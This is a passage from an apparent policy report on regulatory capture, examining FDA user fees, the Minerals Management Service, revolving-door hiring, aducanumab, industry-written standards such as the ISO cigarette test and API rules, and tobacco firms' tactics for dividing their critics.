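To keep fees from replacing public money, the fee law requires the FDA to spend a minimum amount of taxpayers' money on drug review each year. This requirement can affect work that the fees don't pay for. In 2025, Pink Sheet's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers* reported that, according to agency sources, the FDA might have to cut other work to reach the minimum under a proposed budget.

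Industry fees have also determined what the FDA neglected. For the first ten years, the agency could spend the fees on reviewing new drugs but not on monitoring drugs it had already approved. Congress began to relax this restriction in 2002, and the fees now also pay for safety monitoring.

British officials have started to describe companies as customers. MHRA's *Business Plan 2025-2026* (2025) promises "measurable culture change focused on customer service", alongside robust decisions and patient safety. In August 2026 the MHRA (2026) proposed guaranteed timelines and rebates for some of its services. A company that has paid for a review can reasonably expect it on time, but the patients who will take the drug are not customers in this sense.

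### Approvals just before the deadline

The deadlines changed the timing of the FDA's decisions. Carpenter and colleagues examined more than 1,000 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. After the law set a six-month deadline for priority drugs, which offer a significant advance on existing treatments, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. Before the law, approvals did not bunch in the sixth month. The deadline for ordinary drugs was at first twelve months, and approvals bunched in the twelfth. After the deadline moved to ten months in 1997, approvals bunched in the tenth.

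It is harder to say whether the deadlines made the decisions worse. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons or to receive a "black box" warning, the most severe kind on an American label. The painkiller Vioxx was approved close to the deadline and later left the market, according to CTV News.

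The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers. One of its officials noted that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, as Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported. Carpenter rechecked the data, admitted that his team had missed "four or five" black box warnings, and said that the FDA's own records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the results before and after the correction:

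| | Approved just before the deadline | Approved at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 14% had safety problems | 3% |
| Corrected study | 15% (of 88 drugs) | 5% (of 226 drugs) |

The correction reduced the gap from nearly fivefold to threefold. The corrected percentages represent about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few disputed warnings can noticeably change the result.

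In their 2012 paper, Carpenter and colleagues extended the study period and controlled for the disease each drug treats, how new the drug was and how experienced its maker was. They found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that this analysis also contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. After cleaning the data, they found that the link between deadlines and safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had an interest in the answer, and so did Carpenter, who was defending his earlier work.

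Alternatively, difficult drugs may take all the time available for review and also be more dangerous. If so, drugs approved well after the deadline should also be more dangerous, and the comparison group included those drugs. But it also included drugs that the FDA approved quickly because they were simple, so the comparison does not show whether this explanation is right.

Regulators also rush approvals when no fee law sets a deadline. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) examined drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 18.64 per cent of approvals, compared with about 8 per cent if they were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these rushes were associated with significantly more hospitalisations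 and deaths. Cohen and colleagues think officials want to clear pending work before a new period begins, and lean towards approval because approvals can be counted immediately while side effects may take years to appear.

Some of the harm attributed to fees may come from time pressure, whatever its source. A deadline also doesn't force the FDA to approve a drug, since the agency can meet the deadline by rejecting it.

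The benefits of the law are better established. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. BIO says that Americans no longer face much of a "drug lag", the extra time they used to wait for new medicines compared with Europeans. In 2008 the economist Tomas Philipson and three colleagues estimated that faster access had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 had been lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. Even the lowest estimate of years saved is well above the highest estimate of years lost, although the estimate of losses excludes harmful drugs that stayed on the market.

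The public may not have needed the deadlines to get these benefits. The fees also paid for many more reviewers, and staff in the FDA's main drug centre rose from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. Carpenter and three other colleagues found in 2003 that extra staff shortened reviews whether fees or taxes funded the staff. In 2008 he and his co-authors argued, in a passage quoted by Psychiatric Times, that "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines" would keep reviews just as efficient with less risk. If they are right, Congress could have achieved most of the reduction in review times by paying for the reviewers itself.

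User fees are not a proven case of capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof. Congress agreed to the fees openly, patients wanted them, and the public probably gained. But the fees made the FDA lastingly dependent on industry money and gave the industry a regular part in discussions that set the agency's priorities, through which it could plausibly influence the agency.

### The Minerals Management Service

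The US Interior Department set up the Minerals Management Service in 1982 to lease the seabed to oil companies, collect the government's share of what they produced and police the safety of their rigs. In 2008 the agency brought in about $23 billion, which made it one of the government's largest sources of revenue other than taxes. The money went to the Treasury and other public funds, so the agency didn't depend on the industry for its budget as a drug regulator does. But politicians could see the revenue every year, and they couldn't see the accidents that strict safety rules would prevent.

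In September 2008 the US Interior Department's inspector general, Earl Devaney, reported "a culture of ethical failure" in a programme near Denver that collected the government's share of production as oil and gas instead of cash, then sold it. Nineteen employees, about a third of the programme's staff, had accepted gifts from oil and gas companies between 2002 and 2006. Two of them had done so at least 135 times. Some employees had taken drugs or had sex with people from the companies they dealt with.

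A second report, in May 2010, covered safety inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana. Inspectors had accepted meals, hunting trips and tickets to a college football game from companies whose platforms they inspected, mostly before 2007, when the agency dismissed a senior official over a gift. One inspector carried out four inspections of a company's platforms while negotiating a job with it, and recorded no violations. "Obviously, we're all oil industry," the district manager said, explaining that most inspectors had grown up with the people they inspected and had worked on the same platforms.

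On 20 April 2010, a well that the Deepwater Horizon rig was drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion killed 11 workers, and the well spilled oil for 87 days. The crew had misread a pressure test meant to show whether the well was sealed. According to the presidential commission that investigated the disaster, the agency's rules did not require that test or explain how to do it. The commission put most of the blame on BP and its contractors, but it also found that the pursuit of revenue had weakened safety oversight, and that the agency's staff lacked the training and resources to keep up with deep-water drilling. The agency had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, and it relied heavily on technical standards written by the oil industry.

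There is proof of the gifts and the inspector's job negotiations, but no proof that they were connected to the disaster. The Denver employees sold oil and had no part in safety, and a different district office oversaw BP's well. In a chapter of the collection that Carpenter and Moss edited, the political scientist Christopher Carrigan argues that the agency favoured production because presidents, Congress and much of the public wanted more domestic oil, not because the industry had captured it.

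Carrigan's explanation seems to account for the years of weak rules at least as well as capture does, but it does not make the agency's structure any safer. An agency responsible for both revenue and safety will be under pressure to favour revenue, whoever applies that pressure. The Interior Department accepted this within a month of the explosion, when it announced it would split the agency into three bodies, for leasing, safety and revenue collection.

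### The revolving door

The inspector in Louisiana is a small example of the revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the industry it oversees. A much better-known example involves OxyContin, Purdue Pharma's slow-release form of the opioid oxycodone.

The FDA approved OxyContin in December 1995. The original label said that the drug's delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability". Purdue had run no clinical trial to test this, but its sales force relied heavily on the claim. Curtis Wright, the FDA medical officer who led the review, left the agency in 1997 and joined Purdue the following year. Federal prosecutors wrote in a 2006 memo that Purdue employees had spent several days near his office in Maryland, helping him prepare his reviews of the company's application. The FDA removed the claim from the label in 2001, and in 2007 Purdue pleaded guilty to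 misleading doctors and patients about the risk of addiction.

No court has found that Purdue promised Wright a job in exchange for the approval, and it is still unclear who wrote the sentence. The sequence of events looks bad, but Wright was an expert on opioids, so a company that sold them would have wanted to hire him even if he had been a strict reviewer.

Moves like his are common. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad (2016) traced 55 doctors who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs for the FDA between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who had left the agency, 15 went on to work or consult for drug companies. In 2018 the journalist Charles Piller reported in *Science* on 16 medical examiners who had worked on 28 approvals and then left the FDA. Eleven of them were working or consulting for companies they had recently regulated.

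These counts show where reviewers go, but not whether the prospect of these jobs affected their decisions before they left. A specialist in cancer drugs has few employers to choose from besides drug companies. To find an effect, a researcher has to compare an official's decisions about a future employer with decisions about other companies.

In 2018, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied US patent examiners, who each decide many similar applications. Examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them. The effect was strongest in years when the firms were hiring. The extra patents were also of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them. This is good evidence that the hope of a job can make an official more lenient.

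Research on financial regulation points the other way. Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and two colleagues (2015) studied 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, across 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Ambitious lawyers might go easy on defendants to please future employers, or pursue them hard to show their skill. On average, the lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the Commission had obtained tougher results than their colleagues, though there were some signs of the opposite pattern in Washington. Strict and complicated enforcement makes people who understand it more valuable to employers. Consistent with this, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) found that more US bank regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was intense.

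Looking at who does the hiring helps reconcile the two sets of findings. A patent examiner's future employer is the applicant, which gains directly from a favourable decision. A Commission lawyer's future employer is usually a law firm, which gains when its clients fear the regulator and which wants lawyers who win. Drug reviewers can be in either position, because a company may want a former reviewer who knows how to satisfy a demanding agency or one who was lenient on its last application. The worrying case is therefore an official who goes to work for the company whose product he recently judged, which is narrower than the revolving door as a whole.

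Banning regulators' staff from ever moving to industry would make recruitment hard. Governments' new AI institutes face the same difficulty.

### Aducanumab and the effect of close contact

A regulator's staff can come to share a company's view even when no fee, gift or job is involved. The FDA's work with the American company Biogen on aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, suggests how this can happen.

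In March 2019 Biogen stopped its two large trials of the drug because an interim analysis predicted that both would fail. When more data came in, one trial showed a small benefit at the high dose and the other showed none. FDA staff thought the result was worth exploring and began working through the data with the company. Two US House committees later investigated, and their December 2022 report cites an internal FDA review that found at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges with Biogen in the year from July 2019. The true number is unknown because the FDA had not kept proper records of all of them.

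The FDA and Biogen then wrote a joint briefing document for the agency's outside advisers, who met in November 2020. An FDA statistician disagreed with the document's favourable reading of the trials, and his review was included as an appendix. None of the 11 advisers voted that the evidence showed the drug to be effective. In June 2021 the FDA approved it anyway by a different route, on the grounds that it removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, and that this was reasonably likely to help them. FDA officials had told the advisers that the agency was not relying on amyloid as evidence that the drug worked. Three advisers resigned after the approval.

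The House committees called the approval process "rife with irregularities", but they reported no payments or job offers to FDA staff. The FDA defended its close work with Biogen as appropriate for a serious disease with few treatments, and patient groups had pressed hard for approval. Large trials later gave some support to the agency's interest in amyloid, as two other drugs that remove it slowed the disease modestly. Biogen gave up aducanumab in 2024, after Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, severely restricted coverage.

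The record comes closer to showing influence than the one in the OxyContin case, because investigators had emails and meeting records. But it doesn't establish whether Biogen persuaded the officials or they believed in the drug from the start and sought out the company. Either way, by the time the advisers met, the officials who had to judge the application had spent more than a year helping to build the case for it.

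### Warning signs in a regulator's money and staff

Getting a high share of its budget from industry fees is weak evidence that a regulator has been captured, because nearly all large drug regulators now do so and still reject drugs. The terms of the funding and who handles the decision are more informative.

| Arrangement visible from outside | Where it appeared | Possible innocent explanation |
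|---|---|---|
| The regulator's funding lapses unless it reaches a new agreement with industry every few years | FDA user fees | Regular renewal lets lawmakers correct mistakes |
| The regulator loses money for slow decisions but not for bad ones | FDA deadlines | Delay also harms patients |
| Industry money pays for approvals but not for monitoring afterwards | FDA before 2002 | Taxes may pay for the monitoring |
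| One agency earns revenue from an industry and polices its safety | Minerals Management Service | Combining the work saves money and expertise |
| Officials join the company whose product they recently judged | OxyContin | Few other employers need their skills |
| The regulator and the company jointly present the evidence to independent advisers | Aducanumab | A joint document can save the advisers time |
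| The regulator overrules its advisers on grounds they did not get to consider | Aducanumab | New analysis may have come in after they met |

The last two are the most informative, because they concern a particular decision and are harder to explain as routine. Job moves are the hardest to check. The FDA publishes its fee accounts and the minutes of its talks with industry, but Bien and Prasad had to use public sources to piece together where its former reviewers had gone.

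## Technical standards written by the companies they bind

A regulator that takes no money from an industry can still enforce rules the industry wrote. Laws on complicated products often leave the details to a technical standard, an agreed written specification for making, measuring or testing something. For example, a law may cap the tar in a cigarette at 10 milligrams but leave the method for measuring tar to a standard. Whoever writes that standard can have as much say over which cigarettes are legal as the lawmakers who set the cap.

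### How a committee's draft becomes law

The best-known standards body is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a private federation founded in 1947. Its members are national standards bodies, one per country, and thousands of committees and working groups do the technical work. Someone, usually from the industry concerned, proposes a new standard. A working group of experts drafts it, the committee debates the draft, and the national bodies vote. A draft passes if two thirds of the committee's participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes go against it. The standard stays voluntary until a law or a regulator's rule refers to it. Such committees are now writing AI standards too.

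Companies gain influence at each step, partly because ISO doesn't pay the experts. Suppose a standard takes three years and the committee meets twice a year, each time in a different country. At $4,000 a trip, one seat costs $24,000 in travel alone. A multinational can easily afford ten seats, while a small health charity may struggle to afford one. The multinational can also supply test results. If the committee wants to know whether a method gives the same reading in twenty laboratories, and companies own eighteen of them, most of the data will come from companies.

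The national votes offer less protection than they seem to, because each national body forms its position by consulting its own committee, where the same companies' local branches often sit. Lawmakers act last and seldom reopen the technical choices. Someone at Philip Morris wrote in 1990 that arguing with local authorities was difficult, but that they would often accept a "precooked" solution from a credible international organisation.

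### The smoking machine

Laboratories measure tar and nicotine with a machine that puffs on cigarettes and traps the smoke. Under the ISO method, the machine takes a two-second, 35 ml puff once a minute. Most filters have a ring of tiny holes that let in fresh air, and the machine leaves the holes open.

Suppose the holes supply 80 per cent of each puff. The machine's 35 ml puff then contains 7 ml of smoke and 28 ml of fresh air, so the tar reading falls by roughly four fifths. A smoker who covers the holes with lips or fingers gets 35 ml of smoke from a puff of the same size, and can also take bigger puffs or more of them. Smokers often do this without noticing, because they adjust their smoking until they get their usual dose of nicotine.

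Canada's health department later adopted a more intense method, with a 55 ml puff every 30 seconds and all the holes blocked. The machine therefore draws 110 ml a minute instead of 35. The Dutch public health institute, RIVM (2023), used this method on 100 brands in 2018 and compared the results with the ISO figures that manufacturers had declared. Four of the brands show the range (all figures are in milligrams per cigarette):

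| Cigarette | Tar, ISO | Tar, Canadian | Nicotine, ISO | Nicotine, Canadian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro Red | 10.0 | 24.5 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Marlboro Gold | 8.0 | 23.9 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Marlboro Prime | 1.0 | 26.1 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Karelia I | 1.0 | 9.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A smoker who switched from Marlboro Red to Marlboro Prime would cut their tar by 90 per cent according to the ISO figures, but would get slightly more tar and the same nicotine according to the Canadian figures. The median brand had 3.1 times as much tar by the Canadian method as its maker had declared. The gap was widest for brands with low ISO readings. RIVM attributes this mainly to heavily ventilated filters. Karelia I had much less tar than the other three by the Canadian method, but still nearly ten times what its maker had declared.

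*The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco on the Tar, Nicotine* (Winnall, Haynes and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in 24 types of Australian cigarette. Cigarettes with more ventilation had lower readings under the ISO method but not under the Canadian one.

No machine can show what a particular person inhales, and the Canadian method may overstate the dose for smokers who leave some of the holes uncovered. But the health evidence also counts against the ISO readings. Winnall and colleagues report that researchers have found no relationship between machine readings and the risk of most smoking-related diseases. Companies nevertheless sold cigarettes with low readings as "light" or "mild", and people who smoked them were more likely to think them less harmful.

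### Who supplied the method

Governments were willing to use this test. The US Federal Trade Commission specified the first official smoking-machine method in 1966, and said openly when it adopted the test that the purpose was not to measure what any human smoker inhaled. The tobacco industry had the most influence over the international version, which other countries then wrote into their laws.

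In 2001, Stella Bialous and Derek Yach described that influence in the journal *Tobacco Control*, using internal documents that companies had to release after lawsuits. Much of their account concerns CORESTA, a research organisation that tobacco industry chemists set up in the mid-1950s. When ISO's tobacco committee needed research for a standard, it almost always turned to a CORESTA study group. CORESTA then proposed a method, which the committee generally approved with little change.

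A Philip Morris employee wrote in 1993 that the tobacco industry controlled CORESTA completely and made up about 80 per cent of the ISO committee. He thought it best to finish the technical work inside CORESTA and only then get ISO's endorsement. Of the 52 people at the committee's 1995 meeting, only seven said they represented their national standards body. The committee's chairman had worked for Imperial Tobacco and was reputed to have invented one type of ventilated filter.

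Government laboratories tried to take part, and CORESTA's minutes described them as "eager to have their say" after an ISO meeting in 1996. For tests on rolling tobacco, CORESTA planned to settle the methods first and then invite outside laboratories to help validate them. Those laboratories could have tested whether a method gave consistent readings, but it would have been too late to propose a different one.

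A dispute between two of the companies shows that they also knew what was wrong with the test. In the early 1980s British American Tobacco advertised a cigarette called Barclay as having 1 mg of tar. Its filter let in air through four channels, some of which a smoker's lips inevitably blocked. With the channels blocked, Barclay measured 5 mg. Philip Morris protested that the ISO method was unsuitable for such a filter. British American Tobacco replied that every ventilated cigarette delivered more to a person than to a machine, and that Barclay just did so to a greater degree. In 1989 the two companies agreed that CORESTA would devise a new test for channelled filters and leave the measurement of ordinary ventilated cigarettes alone. This removed British American Tobacco's advantage over Philip Morris but kept the low readings that helped both companies.

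The clearest evidence that the method affected a rule comes from Europe, where a 1990 directive capped tar at 15 mg per cigarette. Philip Morris had expected the cap since 1988. A senior manager, Manuel Bourlas, wrote in 1993 that the company had assembled a team from 23 markets to harmonise the national test methods. The resulting ISO method lowered readings by about 1 mg, which took European Marlboros from about 15.5 mg to about 14.5 mg, below the cap. Bourlas stressed that "no product change ever took place".

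This comes close to Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof, because a company deliberately changed a measure and its product then met a public health limit. But national methods did differ, by about 10 per cent, so there was an honest reason to harmonise them. Bourlas may also have exaggerated his team's success, and 1 mg is small compared with the gap that the ventilation holes created.

The documents prove that the industry controlled the committee's work and knew about the test's main flaw, but not that a more balanced committee would have chosen a better test. Health agencies had mostly stayed away from the committee, and Bialous and Yach blamed them for leaving it to the industry.

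### What regulators did about the test

Several regulators dropped the tar readings instead of fixing the test. Australian packs carried them until 2006, when a legal settlement with the consumer regulator also ended the use of words like "light" and "mild". According to Winnall and colleagues, companies switched to words such as "smooth" and "fine" and kept the pack colours that smokers already associated with lighter cigarettes. The US Federal Trade Commission withdrew its support for the machine test in 2008. In 2018, ISO published an intense method that uses the same puffs as Canada's and fully blocks the filter holes. It did not replace the older method, and laboratories use both, as in *Analysis of six aromatic amines in the mainstream smoke of tobacco products*.

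The European Union kept the older ISO method. Its current directive allows at most 10 mg of tar, 1 mg of nicotine and 10 mg of carbon monoxide per cigarette, measured by ISO standards. In 2018 a Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking asked the country's product safety regulator to enforce those limits on cigarettes as people actually smoke them. The regulator refused. In November 2022 a Rotterdam court sided with the foundation and gave the regulator six weeks to start enforcing the law properly, according to DutchNews.nl's *Cigarette testing method may downplay tar, nicotine content, court rules* (2022).

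The regulator then asked for new tests of every filter cigarette on the Dutch market, using the World Health Organization's version of the intense method. RIVM's *What exactly do cigarette smokers inhale?* (2023) reports that every brand exceeded the limits for tar and carbon monoxide. The institute recommended putting the intense method into law.

Meanwhile the case had gone to appeal. The minister responsible said in a letter published in the Dutch official gazette, Officiële bekendmakingen, that the ministry and the regulator were themselves very critical of the ISO method. But the law named that method, so the regulator ended up on the same side as Philip Morris, British American Tobacco and Japan Tobacco's Dutch subsidiary. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 21 April 2026* (2026) lists all three companies as applicants.

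The court ruled that the foundation could not insist on a different method, because it had had access to the ISO standards. It added that the public must have free access to standards that a law like this relies on, and that the EU must pay for it, according to its press release (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026)). This matters because standards bodies usually sell their documents. Europe's main ones, CEN and CENELEC (2026), welcomed the judgment and emphasised that it did not affect their copyright protection.

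The case has gone back to a Dutch tribunal, which will probably not depart far from the European ruling, according to the foundation's website (TabakNee's *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026)). The remaining option is to change the directive. The European Commission has been preparing a revision, but a spokesperson would not confirm that a proposal would come in December (Clearing the Air's *Commission declines to confirm December timetable for EU nicotine rules*). European law still relies on the test that Bialous and Yach criticised more than twenty years ago.

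ISO's tobacco committee has become somewhat more open. The World Health Organization and an alliance of tobacco control groups now have the same liaison status as CORESTA, according to the committee's ISO page. Liaison organisations can read drafts and comment on them but can't vote. The committee is now working on standards for vapes, heated tobacco and nicotine pouches, so health groups have a chance to influence those standards early.

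### The American Petroleum Institute

The American Petroleum Institute (API) is the US oil industry's main lobbying organisation and also runs the committees that write many of the industry's engineering standards. US regulators can make a private standard binding by citing it in a rule, a technique called incorporation by reference. A 1996 law encourages this by directing federal agencies to use privately developed standards where practical. The Minerals Management Service, which policed offshore drilling until 2010, cited dozens of API standards.

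In 1991 the agency considered requiring offshore companies to have a formal system for managing safety. API published a voluntary standard for such systems in 1993, and the agency let companies decide whether to follow it. Regulators did not make API's standard compulsory until October 2010, six months after the Deepwater Horizon blowout. The industry had therefore written the text of the rule, and for 17 years the voluntary version had made it easier for regulators to do without one.

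The presidential commission on the disaster criticised this arrangement in January 2011. ThinkProgress' *Spill Commission* reproduces its judgement that API's reliability as a standard-setter was "compromised by its role as the industry's principal lobbyist and public policy advocate". The commission found that API regularly opposed rules that regulators thought would make drilling safer, because those rules might cost its members more. One industry representative told the commission that API's safety standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", meaning what almost every company could already manage. Federal rules relied on those standards, so they became weaker too.

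API's Erik Milito replied that the commission was condemning an entire industry on the basis of "a single incident" (Van Ryan, 2011, *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*, published on API's site). He was right that one accident is a small sample. The commission drew its conclusion about API from meetings and discussions with industry leaders, and it did not show that a stricter API standard would have prevented the blowout. But the commission's argument doesn't depend on the accident, because API needs its members' agreement to adopt a stricter standard, and those members would have to pay for it.

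The commission wanted the industry to supplement government regulation with a separate safety body, modelled on the one that American nuclear plant operators run (Morse summarises the proposal in *BP Deepwater Horizon*). The industry founded its Center for Offshore Safety later that year, but put it inside API. The campaign group Oil Change International had objected to the plan for the same reason the commission gave.

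### The drug harmonisation council

Industry involvement is harder to judge in the international council that sets testing requirements for new medicines. The drug regulators and industry associations of Europe, Japan and the United States founded it in 1990 as the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH). Each region had its own testing requirements, so companies often had to repeat studies to sell the same drug in all three. ICH's guidelines cover questions such as how to test a drug's shelf life, which animal studies should precede human trials and how to run those trials. ICH also created a common format for applications to approve a drug.

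The sociologists John Abraham and Tim Reed argued in the early 2000s that harmonisation had loosened safety testing while officials presented it as scientific progress. For example, in long-term studies of dogs and other non-rodents, American regulators had generally wanted twelve months of dosing, while Europe accepted six. In 1998 ICH settled on nine months, which lowered the American requirement, while Europe could go on accepting six.

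Defenders can reply that a longer test isn't necessarily better. ICH's experts had looked at past drugs with studies of both lengths and concluded that nine months would detect nearly everything important. If they were right, the extra three months took time and animals' lives while protecting hardly anyone. An outsider would need the same data to check their conclusion, and much of it came from companies' confidential files.

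Other guidelines raised requirements. ICH's 1996 guideline on good clinical practice called for written consent, independent ethical review and checks on trial records. These rules were stricter than those some members, particularly Japan, had previously applied. In *The Lancet* in 2005, David Grimes and colleagues called the guideline a "bronze standard" that relied on informal consensus, and university researchers have complained that its paperwork makes their trials too expensive. Large companies can absorb such costs more easily, so a demanding standard can serve incumbents too, much as Stigler's theory would predict, even if it also protects patients.

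Determining whether ICH lowered or raised standards overall would require reviewing its guidelines one at a time, and the answer would differ by country. ICH is hard to call a proven case of capture, because regulators held half the founding seats, had their own scientists, and were the only ones who could give a guideline final approval. The industry still had considerable influence, since its international federation hosted the secretariat and industry money helped fund it.

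In October 2015 ICH became a non-profit association under Swiss law, with an assembly open to regulators from more countries. According to slides from the Pan American Health Organization, one aim of the reform was to make ICH less dependent on industry funding, but the industry associations remained members.

### Needing expertise without giving up the measure

All of these committees needed company experts. Getting twenty laboratories to report the same tar figure for the same cigarette is hard, and tobacco chemists knew how to do it. But the laboratories can all report 1 mg for a cigarette from which smokers inhale 20 mg. The result depended largely on a separate decision about whether to cover the filter's ventilation holes during testing. That decision required little chemistry and some attention to how people hold cigarettes.

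The same group of people on the ISO committee decided what the test should predict and how to measure it. A regulator can use industry's knowledge more safely if it makes the first decision itself, for example that a test must predict a smoker's actual intake, and then asks company experts how to measure that reliably. It also needs enough staff and laboratory capacity to notice when their answer is wrong.

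### Warning signs in standards

- **Products do much better on the official test than in realistic use.** This is the most informative sign, because an outside laboratory can check it without access to anyone's files. An outdated test can produce the same gap with no improper influence, so it matters who resists replacing it.
- **A product meets a new limit after the test changes, although the product stays the same.** Outsiders can see this if they keep old samples or run both tests side by side.
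- **An industry body supplies the draft and the data, and the committee changes little.** A good draft may need few changes. It is more worrying if outsiders can join only after the choice of method.
- **The organisation that writes the safety standard also lobbies against safety rules.** API did both openly.
- **The law names one method and gives the regulator no quick way to replace it.** Naming a method gives companies certainty, but it left the Dutch regulator defending a test it did not believe in.
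- **Few people outside the industry attend, vote or run the tests.** This is common even for harmless standards, such as those for screws, because hardly anyone else cares about them. It means more when the standard decides how much of a poison a product may contain.

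## How companies divide, fund and absorb their critics

Campaign groups and charities can fill the seats that health agencies left empty on the tobacco standards committee, where they can read the drafts, object to them and tell the press. But most have little money, and they often disagree about how much to demand. Companies have exploited both weaknesses, using a method that some of their consultants have described openly. The company sorts its critics by how willing they are to make a deal. It offers the willing ones money, access or a partnership, then uses their cooperation to make the others look unreasonable.

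### Four types of activist

Ronald Duchin, a partner in the Washington public relations firm Mongoven, Biscoe & Duchin, explained the sorting in a 1991 speech to the US National Cattlemen's Association. Carter, in *Mongoven, Biscoe & Duchin*, gives his four types and his advice on each:

| Type | What they want | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Radicals | To change the whole system | Isolate them |
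| Idealists | To do good, with nothing to gain themselves | Persuade them that their campaign hurts someone, so that they become realists |
| Realists | Gradual improvement within the system | Bring them into a compromise |
| Opportunists | Power, success or attention | Let them share in a partial victory |

Duchin told companies to give the realists "the highest priority". He expected that once the realists settled, the radicals would lose credibility and the opportunists would accept the deal.

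Carter took the speech from books by John Stauber and Sheldon Rampton, critics of the public relations industry, so the account comes from Duchin's opponents. Tobacco company files broadly support it. The cigarette maker RJ Reynolds was paying Duchin's firm $14,000 a month in late 1994. The firm surveyed veterans' organisations about proposed federal rules on indoor air, mainly to interest their leaders in the issue "without appearing to be promoting a specific industry's interest".

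Duchin's partner Jack Mongoven had used a similar approach for Nestlé, which faced a boycott from the late 1970s over its marketing of infant formula in countries where many mothers had no clean water to mix it with. He and a colleague recruited organisations to Nestlé's side, then set up a commission to monitor the company, with former boycotters among its members. The campaigners suspended the boycott in 1984. Carter says Mongoven's approach thwarted it, but the suspension came after Nestlé agreed to follow the World Health Organization's marketing code, which was much of what the campaigners had asked for. They resumed the boycott in 1988, accusing Nestlé of breaking the code by supplying free formula to hospitals. The 1984 agreement looks like a victory for the campaign, but the dispute in 1988 makes the episode look more like successful co-optation.

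### Project Sunrise

The fullest record of such a plan comes from Philip Morris. In 1995 the company began Project Sunrise, an effort to keep smoking and the company socially acceptable that was meant to run until 2006. In a 1996 planning document, quoted in Tobacco Tactics' *Project Sunrise*, the company attributed the tobacco control movement's strength to its funding, credibility and unity, and proposed to weaken all three. Joshua Slavitt, a policy director at the company, recommended building relationships with "moderate" groups to "disrupt the ATI's [anti-tobacco industry's] cohesion".

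Slavitt thought laws against selling cigarettes to minors were the most promising subject for a partnership. If a health group accepted the offer, Philip Morris could advertise their cooperation. If the group refused, the company could ask whether the group really wanted to protect children or to ban smoking altogether. The offer also put few sales at risk, because researchers had found little evidence that such laws reduced teenage smoking.

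Researchers later worked through about 600 internal documents on the project. The documents show that the company carried out some parts of the plan much more fully than others:

| Part of the plan | What the company did |
|---|---|
| Study the movement | Its consultants researched groups, leaders and funders from 1997 to 1999 and built a searchable database |
| Befriend moderates | The youth organisation 4-H accepted money for an anti-smoking programme in 1998, but many state and local clubs refused it. A large health foundation turned down a meeting |
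| Cut the movement's funding | It had some contact with a congressman who wanted tax investigations of health charities, but there is little other evidence |
| Damage the movement's credibility | It drafted articles calling campaigners extremists, but a newspaper search found none of these in print |

After the trouble with 4-H, a 1999 company presentation advised approaching local groups before national ones, because critics would find that harder to detect.

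The documents prove what Philip Morris intended, but not how well the plan worked. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the company rose from 23 per cent in 1999 to 39 per cent in 2000, but the company was also advertising its charity work heavily at the time, which could explain the rise. Mentions of the project stop in 2000, but executives had known since the 1998 legal settlements that outsiders might read whatever they wrote. Some later efforts went badly. *The Big Why* (McDaniel and Malone, 2012) calls the company's search for "corporate social value" a failure in its title.

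The divisions Philip Morris hoped to use already existed. Some campaigners wanted fewer people to smoke, while others wanted to put the cigarette companies out of business, and they would have argued about working with the industry anyway. They did argue when the company backed federal tobacco regulation in the early 2000s.

Isolating radicals may not weaken a movement. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* reports an experiment in which some participants read about animal rights activists who blocked traffic and threw blood over meat lorries, while others read about peaceful protests. Those who read about the radical tactics then supported a more moderate group more strongly. A company that draws attention to radicals may therefore strengthen its moderate partner, which benefits the company only if it can accept the partner's demands.

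### Patient groups and drug companies

Philip Morris had to look for partners among people who mostly disliked it. Drug companies find partners more easily, because patients want better drugs and often want them sooner. Patient groups lobby for faster approvals, insurance coverage and research money, and officials tend to trust them because they speak for sick people.

*Conflicts of Interest for Patient-Advocacy Organizations* (McCoy, Carniol and colleagues, 2017) examined 104 of the largest American patient groups, each with revenue of at least $7.5 million a year. Of these, 86 (83 per cent) reported money from drug, device or biotechnology companies. Most of the other 18 gave no information about donors, and only one group said it refused such money. At least 39 per cent of the 104 groups had a current or former industry executive on the board.

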